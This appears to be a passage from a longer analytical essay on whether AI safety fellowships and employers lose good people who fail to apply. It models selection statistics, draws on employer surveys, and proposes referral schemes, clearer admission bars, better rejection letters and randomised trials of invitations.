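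A fellowship with 2,200 applicants and 120 places, about the size of MATS's summer 2026 round, selects 5.45% of applicants, so the cutoff z is 1.60 and φ(z)/p is 2.03. With r at 0.5, the average fellow is 1.01 standard deviations better than the average applicant. If 440 more people (20%) of the same quality apply, φ(z)/p rises to 2.10 and the average fellow improves by only 0.04 standard deviations.

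The gain is small because only about 20 of the 440 newcomers get in, and each replaces someone who was just above the old cutoff. On average, the successful newcomers are 1.05 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.82 for the people they replace. The fellowship therefore gains 0.23 standard deviations on each of the 20 swaps, or 4.6 in total, spread over 120 fellows.

A specialist post with ten candidates looks more sensitive to missing applicants than the fellowship does. The best of ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 scores 1.87. Doubling the pool therefore raises the merit of the person hired by 0.16 standard deviations if r is 0.5. That gain takes ten more candidates, so each adds about 0.016 standard deviations, compared with 0.010 for each extra applicant to the fellowship.

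### If the people who stay away are better

The loss is much larger if the 440 absent people are, on average, one standard deviation better than those who apply. With r at 0.5, the score picks up half of that advantage, so the newcomers score 0.5 higher on average. Write Q(x) for the share of a normal distribution above x. The new cutoff c has to fill 120 places from both groups:

2,200 × Q(c) + 440 × Q(c − 0.5) = 120

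The solution is a cutoff of 1.81. About 3.5% of the original applicants exceed it and take 78 places, and 9.6% of the newcomers exceed it and take 42. The original applicants who get in have an average merit of 1.10. The successful newcomers average 1.89, which is their head start of 1 plus 0.89 from selection. The average over all 120 fellows is

(78 × 1.10 + 42 × 1.89) / 120 = 1.38

That is 0.36 more than the 1.01 the fellowship had without them, or nearly ten times the gain from 440 people of ordinary quality.

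| Gain in average merit (standard deviations) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, 440 more applicants of the same quality | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Single post, 20 candidates instead of 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Fellowship, 440 more applicants who are one standard deviation better | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The loss therefore depends much more on who is missing than on r. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (2019), a post from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, mentions in a footnote that the best candidates often need strong encouragement to apply, because they are busy or underestimate their own abilities. The Ethiopian experiment that paid people to apply also attracted unusually able applicants.

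At the political science conference, by contrast, the committee accepted about one in four marginal applicants and 60% of those who applied unprompted. If scores are normally distributed, those rates imply that marginal applicants scored about 0.87 standard deviations lower on average. With the same gap, a fellowship that accepts one in twenty would admit only about 3 of 440 marginal applicants, and the average fellow would hardly change. The conference's sample was small, but the calculation shows that a modest difference in average scores matters much more when the cutoff is strict.

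### Filling an empty place

All these gains assume that the programme has a fixed number of places, so each newcomer displaces someone. *Slot hiring vs bar hiring*, a management blog post from Same Page, calls this slot hiring. The organisation decides in advance how many people to take and picks the best it can find. In bar hiring, it sets a standard and takes everyone who meets it, so the number of offers depends on the strength of the pool.

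If the fellowship above kept its cutoff at 1.60 and had room for everyone who cleared it, the same 440 applicants would add 24 fellows, as good on average as the other 120. With a fixed number of places, they would instead replace 20 weaker fellows, for a gain of 0.23 standard deviations per replacement.

The number of candidates matters even more for the single post if the employer would rather leave it empty than hire someone below a certain standard. Suppose that standard is 1.5 standard deviations above the average score, which about 7% of candidates reach. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one reaches it is 50%, and with 20 it is 75%. In this case, the extra ten candidates matter mainly because they make a vacancy less likely.

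Posts like this probably exist in AI safety. The leaders Barnes surveyed in 2025 had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The shortage of senior supervisors that John Teichman described for MATS soon limits how many junior researchers an organisation can hire, even if more of them clear its bar. Same Page predicts that an organisation will raise its bar if too many people clear it at once, which makes the number of places nearly fixed again.

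### How replaceable is the best candidate?

The calculations so far treat merit as normally distributed, like height. In a post, 80,000 Hours asked what happens if it is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else. They used a spreadsheet to simulate applicant pools of different sizes and compared the best candidate with the second-best.

With a normal distribution, the gap between the top two applicants shrinks as more people apply and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. With a log-normal distribution, in which a person's output is e^(σx) and x is normally distributed, how the gap changes depends on the spread, σ. When σ is about 0.4, the gap stays the same however many people apply. When σ is higher, the gap grows as more people apply, so the best candidate becomes harder to replace.

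A larger pool contains more people who are nearly as good as the best one, but it is also more likely to contain somebody exceptional. The table below shows the net effect, with the top two candidates placed at their average positions on a normal distribution. In a pool of 100, for example, they are 2.51 and 2.15 standard deviations above the mean.

| Gap between best and second-best | 10 applicants | 100 applicants | 1,000 applicants |
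|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (standard deviations) | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.4 (multiples of the median person's output) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 (multiples of the median person's output) | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

A σ of 0.4 means someone one standard deviation above the median produces about 1.5 times as much as the median person, and a σ of 1 means about 2.7 times as much. 80,000 Hours was very unsure which value is closer to the truth. It had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but it suspected that output varies widely in academic research. It also noted that output may vary less among applicants than in the population, because people who would be bad at a job don't consider it and overqualified people look for something more senior.

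When candidates vary widely, the top one is much harder to replace than the last person admitted to a large group. Using the log-normal distribution, 80,000 Hours found that the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. One organisation hiring ten people at once had reported difficulty choosing between such close candidates. Candidates near the cutoff for a fellowship with 120 places would also differ little, but the fellowship would still lose a lot if one of its few exceptional people didn't apply.

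Employers also can't see the true gap between applicants. When 80,000 Hours added measurement error to its spreadsheet, the gaps shrank. In the normal model, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and true ability, the highest scorer of 100 applicants is better than the runner-up only about 56% of the time.

### What employers say a good hire is worth

Surveys of employers are another way to judge how far apart the top candidates are, though the published figures are old and come from effective altruism organisations generally. In the survey question closest to AI safety, 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) asked leaders what Open Philanthropy, a large funder, should pay to add someone able to get a job in technical safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers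 was $2.5 million, and the middle 80% ranged from $350,000 to $8.2 million.

Respondents to the same survey estimated how much money an organisation would need to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work for anyone for three years. The median was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one. These estimates are for people the organisation had already found, vetted and trained, and they don't account for whoever would have filled the post instead, so they don't measure the value of an extra applicant.

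80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much* (2019) later advised readers not to base career decisions on these estimates. Most respondents had thought about their answers for only a couple of minutes and could easily have forgotten how much management time a hire takes up. They may also have found it hard to imagine how they would adjust to losing someone.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* asked better questions of 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. Respondents estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first in a typical hiring round, and how much would make up for leaving the role empty instead of making a hire.

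| Average estimate | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the role instead of leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

On these figures, filling an empty post is worth about three times as much as getting the first choice instead of the second. A few very high answers raise the averages, and the median gap between first and second choice was only $50,000 for a junior hire and $225,000 for a senior one. Individual answers differed by a factor of 100 or more, and some respondents found the questions too difficult. Rethink Priorities says that the organisers chose attendees with a focus on branding and funding decisions, so few may have been thinking of a safety researcher.

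Taken literally, the averages make the first choice worth about one and a half times as much as the second. In a pool of 100, a log-normal distribution would need a very wide spread, with a σ of about 1.1, to produce that ratio. But much smaller differences in output can have the same effect once an employer subtracts the cost of managing someone. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. A person who produces $150,000 is then worth $50,000, while one who produces $110,000 is worth only $10,000, so 36% more output makes the first person worth five times as much. A third candidate produces $100,000 and adds nothing. Management costs may therefore also explain why some safety organisations prefer an empty post to a mediocre hire.

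### "Someone better will apply"

For a job with one opening, people who expect a better candidate to apply are often right. Someone one standard deviation above the average applicant has almost no chance of being the best of 100. But the assessment is noisy, so with r at 0.5 they have about a 2% chance of getting the top score, twice the average applicant's chance.

Expecting a better candidate to apply is not much of a reason to stay away, even if the prediction is correct. If a better candidate does apply and the employer recognises them, the weaker applicant has only lost a few hours. If no better candidate applies, staying away deprives the employer of the full difference in value between this person and whoever gets the job. Using the median estimate of $50,000 for a junior post, even a 2% chance of being the real first choice is worth $1,000 to the employer, more than most people would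 charge for an hour or two on a form.

The argument is stronger when the employer makes mistakes, because a person who somehow knew they were worse than the likely hire, and cared only about the result, should hope not to be picked by accident. For a large fellowship, though, the relevant comparison is with the last person admitted. That person's score is 1.60 standard deviations above average, but with r at 0.5 their expected merit is only 0.80 standard deviations above average. About 21% of applicants, or some 470 of 2,200, are better than that. Any of them who got in would improve the fellowship, even though hundreds of better people had applied for its 120 places.

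The share whose admission would be an improvement rises to 32% if r is 0.3 and falls to 13% if r is 0.7. The worse a programme is at selecting people, the less reason a good but unexceptional person has to not apply for the sake of other applicants.

The reasoning does more harm when many people follow it. Suppose that half of 4,400 potential applicants stay away for this reason, regardless of how good they are. The average fellow is then 0.14 standard deviations worse than if everyone had applied. The loss is larger if the stronger half of the potential applicants are more inclined to defer to others.

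80,000 Hours points out that even a fully replaceable hire frees somebody else to do other useful work. If a fellow takes the 120th place at one programme, the next candidate may go to another programme that has a place to spare. The field then gains one more person, even though the first programme gains almost nothing.

### What more applications cost

Extra applicants take up their own time and other people's. If each MATS form takes one or two hours, 2,200 applicants spend 2,200 to 4,400 hours. Another 440 applicants would spend 440 to 880 hours, or 11 to 22 full-time working weeks, and about 420 of them would be rejected.

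Later stages take longer but involve fewer people. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage* reports that in summer 2026, streams invited 519 applicants to a test or interview or otherwise considered them closely. A larger pool doesn't necessarily raise that number, because the number depends on how many people the streams can assess.

One applicant, yeedrag, logged about 61 hours applying to seven programmes and received three offers. The Astra fellowship took 17.5 of those hours, including a coding test that also counted for MATS, while the ERA fellowship made an offer after only 3.5 hours.

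Reviewers would need about 73 hours to assess 440 more forms for the programme at ten minutes each. MATS would need less time because a language model does the first grading. The choice is harder for an employer that tests everyone thoroughly. 80,000 Hours gives people a trial before hiring them, which takes days of both sides' time and limits how many candidates it can consider. Even thorough assessment may not show who is good. 80,000 Hours quotes Luke Muehlhauser as saying that, in its 2018 search for research analysts, Open Philanthropy usually could not tell who was a good fit until about two months into an in-person trial.

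Against these costs, the fellowship gains 4.6 standard deviations from 440 applicants of ordinary quality. At $50 an hour, the applicants' time is worth $22,000 to $44,000. The extra applications therefore break even if a fellow who is one standard deviation better is worth about $5,000 to $10,000 more over three months. If r is only 0.3, the figure rises to between $8,000 and $16,000. MATS pays each fellow a $19,200 stipend over that period, so the lower figures are plausible, but the higher ones are less certain. If the newcomers resemble the conference's marginal applicants, the extra applications bring no gain to offset these costs.

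The harm done by rejections is harder to estimate. If the number of places is fixed, 440 more applicants mean 440 more rejections, including 20 for people who would otherwise have been fellows. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, written by someone who has received several rejections, warns that they can drive people out of the field. It distinguishes near misses, who would have been a good fit if there had been room, from people who need more training or are unlikely ever to be suitable.

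The 20 displaced fellows all narrowly miss selection. If they join other programmes that have empty places, the newcomers' applications add as many as 20 people to the field. If they give up, the field stays the same size, but the 20 people who replace them are 0.23 standard deviations better.

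## What fellowships and employers can do, and how to test it

Before trying to attract more people, a programme should find out whether it is short of places or short of applicants, because extra applicants help far more if it has places to fill.

### Checking for empty places

After reviewers have scored everyone and before offers go out, a programme could ask them how many applicants they would take if money and mentors were unlimited. If that number exceeds the number of places, the programme is place-limited, which the acceptance rate doesn't show. The programme should ask separately for each mentor or track, because the answers may differ as much as application numbers do between SPAR's projects.

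A programme that expects to leave places empty should check its selection standard before it advertises. It could mix its best rejected applications with its weakest accepted ones and give them to reviewers who don't know which are which. If the reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, the programme has been turning away people it could have accepted.

Sydney AI Safety said openly that it wanted to add a Melbourne group to its 2026 fellowship, but only if enough people applied. Employers looking for senior staff often have a similar problem. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said their main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk.

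A programme limited by its number of places may gain more from adding places than from attracting more applicants. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Its rough guess is that the last person it admits is still about as strong as before, so the supply of good applicants seems to have kept up with this growth.

### Finding out who is absent

Before the call opens, a programme can ask its mentors, former fellows and referees to name a few suitable people. Reviewers then judge them from their published work, and after the deadline the programme checks which of them applied. Suppose reviewers think 60 of the named people are good enough, and 35 of those 60 apply. The other 25 are missing, which is 71 for every 100 who applied, by the formula used for the college tests. This method covers only people whom somebody in the field already knows, and they are more likely than others to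 have heard about the opening.

Some programmes also have the email addresses of people who expressed interest. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) links to a form for people interested in future opportunities, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offers one for later rounds of its governance fellowship. Anyone who fills in such a form but doesn't apply knew about the programme and was curious about it. Programmes can just as easily find people who started an application and abandoned it.

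The programme can then ask these people why they stayed away. They may not admit to low confidence, or even recognise it, so numerical questions are safer than a list of reasons. The programme can ask what chance they gave themselves of getting in, how much research experience they thought a typical fellow had, and how many hours they expected the application to take, then compare the answers with its own records. It can also ask whether they would have accepted an offer, to identify people who, like Donna Strickland, didn't want the post.

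| What non-applicants report | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| They think fellows have far more experience than fellows really have | A mistaken belief about the bar | A stated bar, with examples of people admitted |
| They know the bar but think they fall below it | Self-doubt | A personal invitation from someone who knows their work |
| They missed the call or didn't know how to apply | Ignorance | A personal invitation with instructions |
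| They expected the application to take too long | Application cost | A short first form, with harder tests later |
| They came close last time and gave up | Discouragement | Feedback and an invitation to reapply |
| They would have refused an offer | Pay, location or other plans | A change to the post itself, or nothing |

### Stating the bar

Most safety programmes say what they don't require. Anthropic does not require fellows to have a doctorate or publications, and it points to successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. GovAI has no strict degree requirement, though it expects the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. These statements correct some false beliefs, but readers still have to guess what is required.

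Examples of successful applicants help a little more. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions an 18-year-old computer science undergraduate and a software engineer with 20 years of experience. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow whom several other programmes had rejected asks fellowships to publish much more about their fellows, including their education, technical background and earlier work in AI safety. The writer hopes this would encourage people with a good chance to apply and discourage those without one.

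For that, readers also need to know how many people with each background applied. Suppose a fellowship takes 120 people, 40 of whom had no experience in machine learning. If 1,600 of its 2,200 applicants had no such experience, their success rate was 2.5%, compared with 13% for everyone else. Readers who saw only the intake figures could think the fellowship was more welcoming to these applicants than it was. MATS already has most of the data for such a table, and publishing it would take very little work. Many applicants will have other strengths that the table leaves out, so the programme should present the rates as group averages.

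Programmes can also explain the standard in person. Before Pivotal's 2026 deadline, Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact held *Inside Pivotal*, a session where people could learn what strong applicants look like and question one of Pivotal's directors. If programmes recorded such sessions, people who are too unsure of themselves to attend could still watch.

### Inviting people by name

Several organisations now pay for referrals. Pivotal offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. Forethought offers £5,000 for a research fellow and £10,000 for a senior one, and suggests that referrers consider favourite bloggers, commenters on LessWrong and the smartest early-career researchers they know. GovAI also has a referral form.

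The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship's *Referral Form* offers only $200, but it includes a useful follow-up. If a referred person doesn't apply within a few days, staff write to encourage them and, if the referrer agrees, mention who suggested them. These messages resemble the emails that doubled applications to the political science conference, but they go to people someone has already picked out. Learning that a respected colleague recommended you is also evidence about your ability, which a general appeal can't provide.

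Because referral rewards depend on acceptance, the easiest way to earn one is to name a strong candidate who was going to apply anyway. Forethought doesn't pay for people it had already planned to contact, and the Cooperative AI fellowship excludes people who have already applied or been in touch. Neither rule excludes a candidate just because they were about to apply. A programme could ask referred applicants whether they had planned to apply before anyone suggested it, though some will say no so that a friend gets the reward.

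An invitation should also explain how to apply well, which the conference's emails did not do. OpenAI's safety fellowship requires letters of reference, according to Notebookcheck, so an invitation to apply there should mention them and arrive weeks before the deadline.

Fellowships and employers can also invite people from groups that rarely apply. Some AI safety programmes are for particular groups, such as a governance fellowship for South-East Asia. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional routes might overlook, including technical researchers new to machine learning and policy professionals with backgrounds in national security or biosecurity. In the advertisement for its 2026 fellowships, Anthropic says that people from under-represented groups are more prone to impostor syndrome, and asks them not to rule themselves out. But fellows must have the right to work in the United States,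 Britain or Canada and live there during the programme, so encouragement can't help an otherwise eligible researcher in Jakarta who doesn't meet those conditions.

### Making the first step shorter

Pivotal shortened its application in 2026 after its calculator showed how much application time mattered. The main form now takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. MIRI's form takes 45 to 60 minutes. By contrast, yeedrag spent nine hours applying to SPAR, eight of them before the interviews.

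MATS could cut more from its application. *Stream–applicant matching*, part of its analysis of the summer 2026 round, found that some applicants ended up with streams they had not chosen on the first form, and recommends making the question about stream choice optional. The overview of the same analysis recommends cutting a test of research judgement from two parts to one because the parts largely repeated each other.

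Choosing mentors takes time that is easy to overlook. The MATS fellow who wrote about interviewing points out that reading about ten mentors for 20 minutes each takes over three hours, before the applicant has answered any questions. Publishing the mentor list early would let applicants spread out the reading. The fellow also asks programmes to allow two weekends for each later stage and to avoid each other's deadlines, which would help people with full-time jobs most.

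A shorter form gives reviewers less information and attracts more applicants, so programs have to rely more on a later test to choose among them. GovAI sensibly puts its 20-minute test before the longer, paid work test. It also sometimes adapts the fellowship for exceptional senior candidates who can't take part on the usual terms, and MATS considers remote places for exceptional people. Flexible terms like these can attract experienced people who would refuse an ordinary place however short the form was.

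### Keeping the people who came close

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that almost all of them invite people to reapply, so applicants who came close can't learn that from the invitation. Some programmes do better. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter for different reasons. MATS gave one applicant who had reached the third stage long personal feedback on their work test, much of it written by language models. The Horizon Accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and offers them $400 towards having someone review their applications.

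Two rejection letters are probably enough for a small programme, as long as they differ in substance. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* provides one for near misses and another for people who need much more preparation. The first tells applicants that they were among the strongest. But the second says that there were many more strong applicants than places and that rejection is "not a judgement on your potential", and it invites people to apply again. A weak applicant could easily take this to mean that they had nearly got in. It would be kinder to name the experience they lack.

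Applicants who narrowly miss a place may also suit another programme. Zurek suggests letting them go straight to a later stage of that programme's selection process, and the MATS fellow proposes letters of recommendation that describe the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and why the programme couldn't take them. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database through which organisations could share information about applicants who consent. The main doubt is whether programmes trust each other's judgement enough to use it.

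None of these organisations appears to have published a test of its referral rewards, appeals or rejection letters. The evidence on whether the programmes themselves work is little better. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that none of the 17 programmes it checked, including MATS, SPAR and the Anthropic fellowship, had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Someone replying for MATS said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has studied MATS's effects in detail but has not published the results.

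### Why not encourage everyone?

When a programme accepts about 5% of applicants, a general appeal for applications mostly produces rejections. If the people who respond are accepted at the same rate as everyone else and each spend two hours on the form, together they spend 40 hours for every place they win. If they are weaker than other applicants by as much as the conference's marginal applicants seem to have been, only about 0.6% will be accepted, and the total rises to more than 300 hours per place.

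Some people risk far more than two hours. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* describes someone with a stable job who donates to causes they care about, then takes an unpaid sabbatical to prepare for and apply to safety jobs. If they fail, they have lost months of pay, and the causes may have lost donations. Even Pivotal, which wants hesitant people to apply, says that someone with a 1% chance, a strong alternative job and doubts about the career probably shouldn't apply.

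Personal invitations avoid most of this effort and disappointment. If one in four invited applicants succeeds, the four spend a total of eight hours on forms for each place, and only three are disappointed. But invitations go to people whom someone already knows. In Florida, teachers and parents overlooked many able children until the district tested every child. A programme can reduce this problem by asking its contacts to suggest people outside AI safety, or by inviting everyone who did well in a course or competition.

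Targeted invitations are therefore the better choice for most place-limited programmes. An applicant-limited programme can use a general appeal, since filling an empty place with one good person may justify many unsuccessful applications. The appeal should still say whom it is for. MATS does this for its new residency, which supports up to 30 experienced researchers a year. It tells people who have "a serious body of work" but lack conventional credentials that it would rather they applied than ruled themselves out, so beginners can tell that the residency isn't meant for them.

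### A trial a fellowship could run

A programme that knows of more people than it has time to write to can test whether invitations work by choosing at random whom to invite. It draws up the list before the call opens and invites half the people on it. The other half can still apply if they see the public announcement. The reviewers must not know who received an invitation, and the programme should write down beforehand which results it will compare.

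If invited people talk to colleagues who were not invited, the colleagues may apply too, and the effect of the invitation will look smaller than it is. Inviting either everyone in a laboratory or no one avoids this but requires more people in the study.

Let p₁ be the share of uninvited people who apply and p₂ the share of invited people who do. The number of people needed in each group is about

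n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if invitations did nothing, the trial would still report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. For a rise in applications from 2% to 4%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140

Acceptances are rarer than applications, so detecting an effect on them requires many more people. The conference accepted about 1.3% of the students it had not emailed and 2.0% of those it had. Detecting that difference requires about 5,200 people per group. The conference had fewer than 2,000 per group, which gave it only about a 40% chance of detecting the difference.

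A selective fellowship would need far more people to detect a change in acceptances, about 78,000 per group. If it accepts 5% of the people who apply unprompted and 2.5% of the marginal applicants, the same rise in applications increases acceptances from 0.10% to 0.15% of the list.

Acceptances are also a misleading measure when places are fixed. Each invited person who gets in takes a place from someone else, possibly someone in the uninvited group, so the difference between the groups grows even though the programme admits no more people. A better measure is how many people in each group reach a score the programme set in advance. MATS could count the people ranked by at least one stream, since streams can rank more people than they have room for.

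Trials with people who are already close to applying can be much smaller. The table uses the same formula. The 64% is roughly the share of people who finished MATS's summer 2025 application among those who started it, and the other rates in the last three rows are guesses.

| What the trial compares | Without the change | With it | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications after a general email | 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
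| Acceptances after a general email | 1.3% | 2.0% | 5,200 |
| Completed applications with a shorter form | 64% | 70% | 960 |
| Near misses who reapply after personal feedback | 25% | 35% | 325 |
| Named people who apply after an invitation | 20% | 35% | 135 |

MATS could test a shorter form in a single round, because 2,203 people applied in summer 2026. A feedback trial would take two rounds, because streams closely considered 519 people that round and ranked 189, which leaves 330 near misses. The trial of named people needs only 270 names, which MATS's 100 or so mentors could supply if each suggested three people and few suggestions overlapped.

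### Why programmes should share their data

Even a successful trial of this size would provide little evidence about how good the extra applicants were. With 1,140 people per group, about 46 invited and 23 uninvited people would apply, so about 23 of the 46 would be marginal applicants. Every applicant could take the same work test, marked by reviewers who don't know who was invited. Doubling the gap between the two groups' average scores would then estimate how much the marginal applicants differ from the people who would have applied anyway, with a margin of error of about one standard deviation. The conference's marginal applicants seem to have been about 0.87 standard deviations weaker, a difference within that margin. Combining ten such trials would reduce the margin to about 0.3.

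Programmes also compete for many of the same people. An invitation from one may take an applicant from another, or lead someone to discover a third that suits them better. Programmes could detect either effect only by sharing records. Those that run trials together should assign each person once, so that nobody is in the invited group at one fellowship and the uninvited group at another, and should agree on which results to record.

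Those results should include what people do later. A mentor's rating at the end of the fellowship is useful, but only people who got in have one. Thomas-Walters suggests recording who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. LinkedIn often shows this without a survey, including for rejected applicants, whether or not they were invited.

Thomas-Walters also proposes using the same outcome to measure what fellowships achieve, by comparing people who scored just above the cutoff with those just below it. Since selection scores are imprecise, the two groups should be similar except that one got a place. If those just below the cutoff do almost as well elsewhere, the field loses little when a newcomer displaces one of them.

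A large difference would be fairly easy to detect. If 75% of admitted people and 55% of near misses were working in the field, a study would need about 85 people in each group. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so it would need two rounds to reach that number. Distinguishing 75% from 70% would take about 1,250 people in each group, and no single programme is likely to collect that many near misses soon. Programmes collected past applicants' scores to choose fellows, so they need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the scores for research. For future rounds, a consent tick-box on the application form would be enough.

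One reader of the audit wanted MATS to go further and admit people at random from among its best applicants. MATS replied that it has only a few years before very capable AI arrives and shouldn't give its most valuable mentors even slightly weaker fellows. That objection doesn't apply to a trial of invitations, because mentors would still choose the applicants they think are best.
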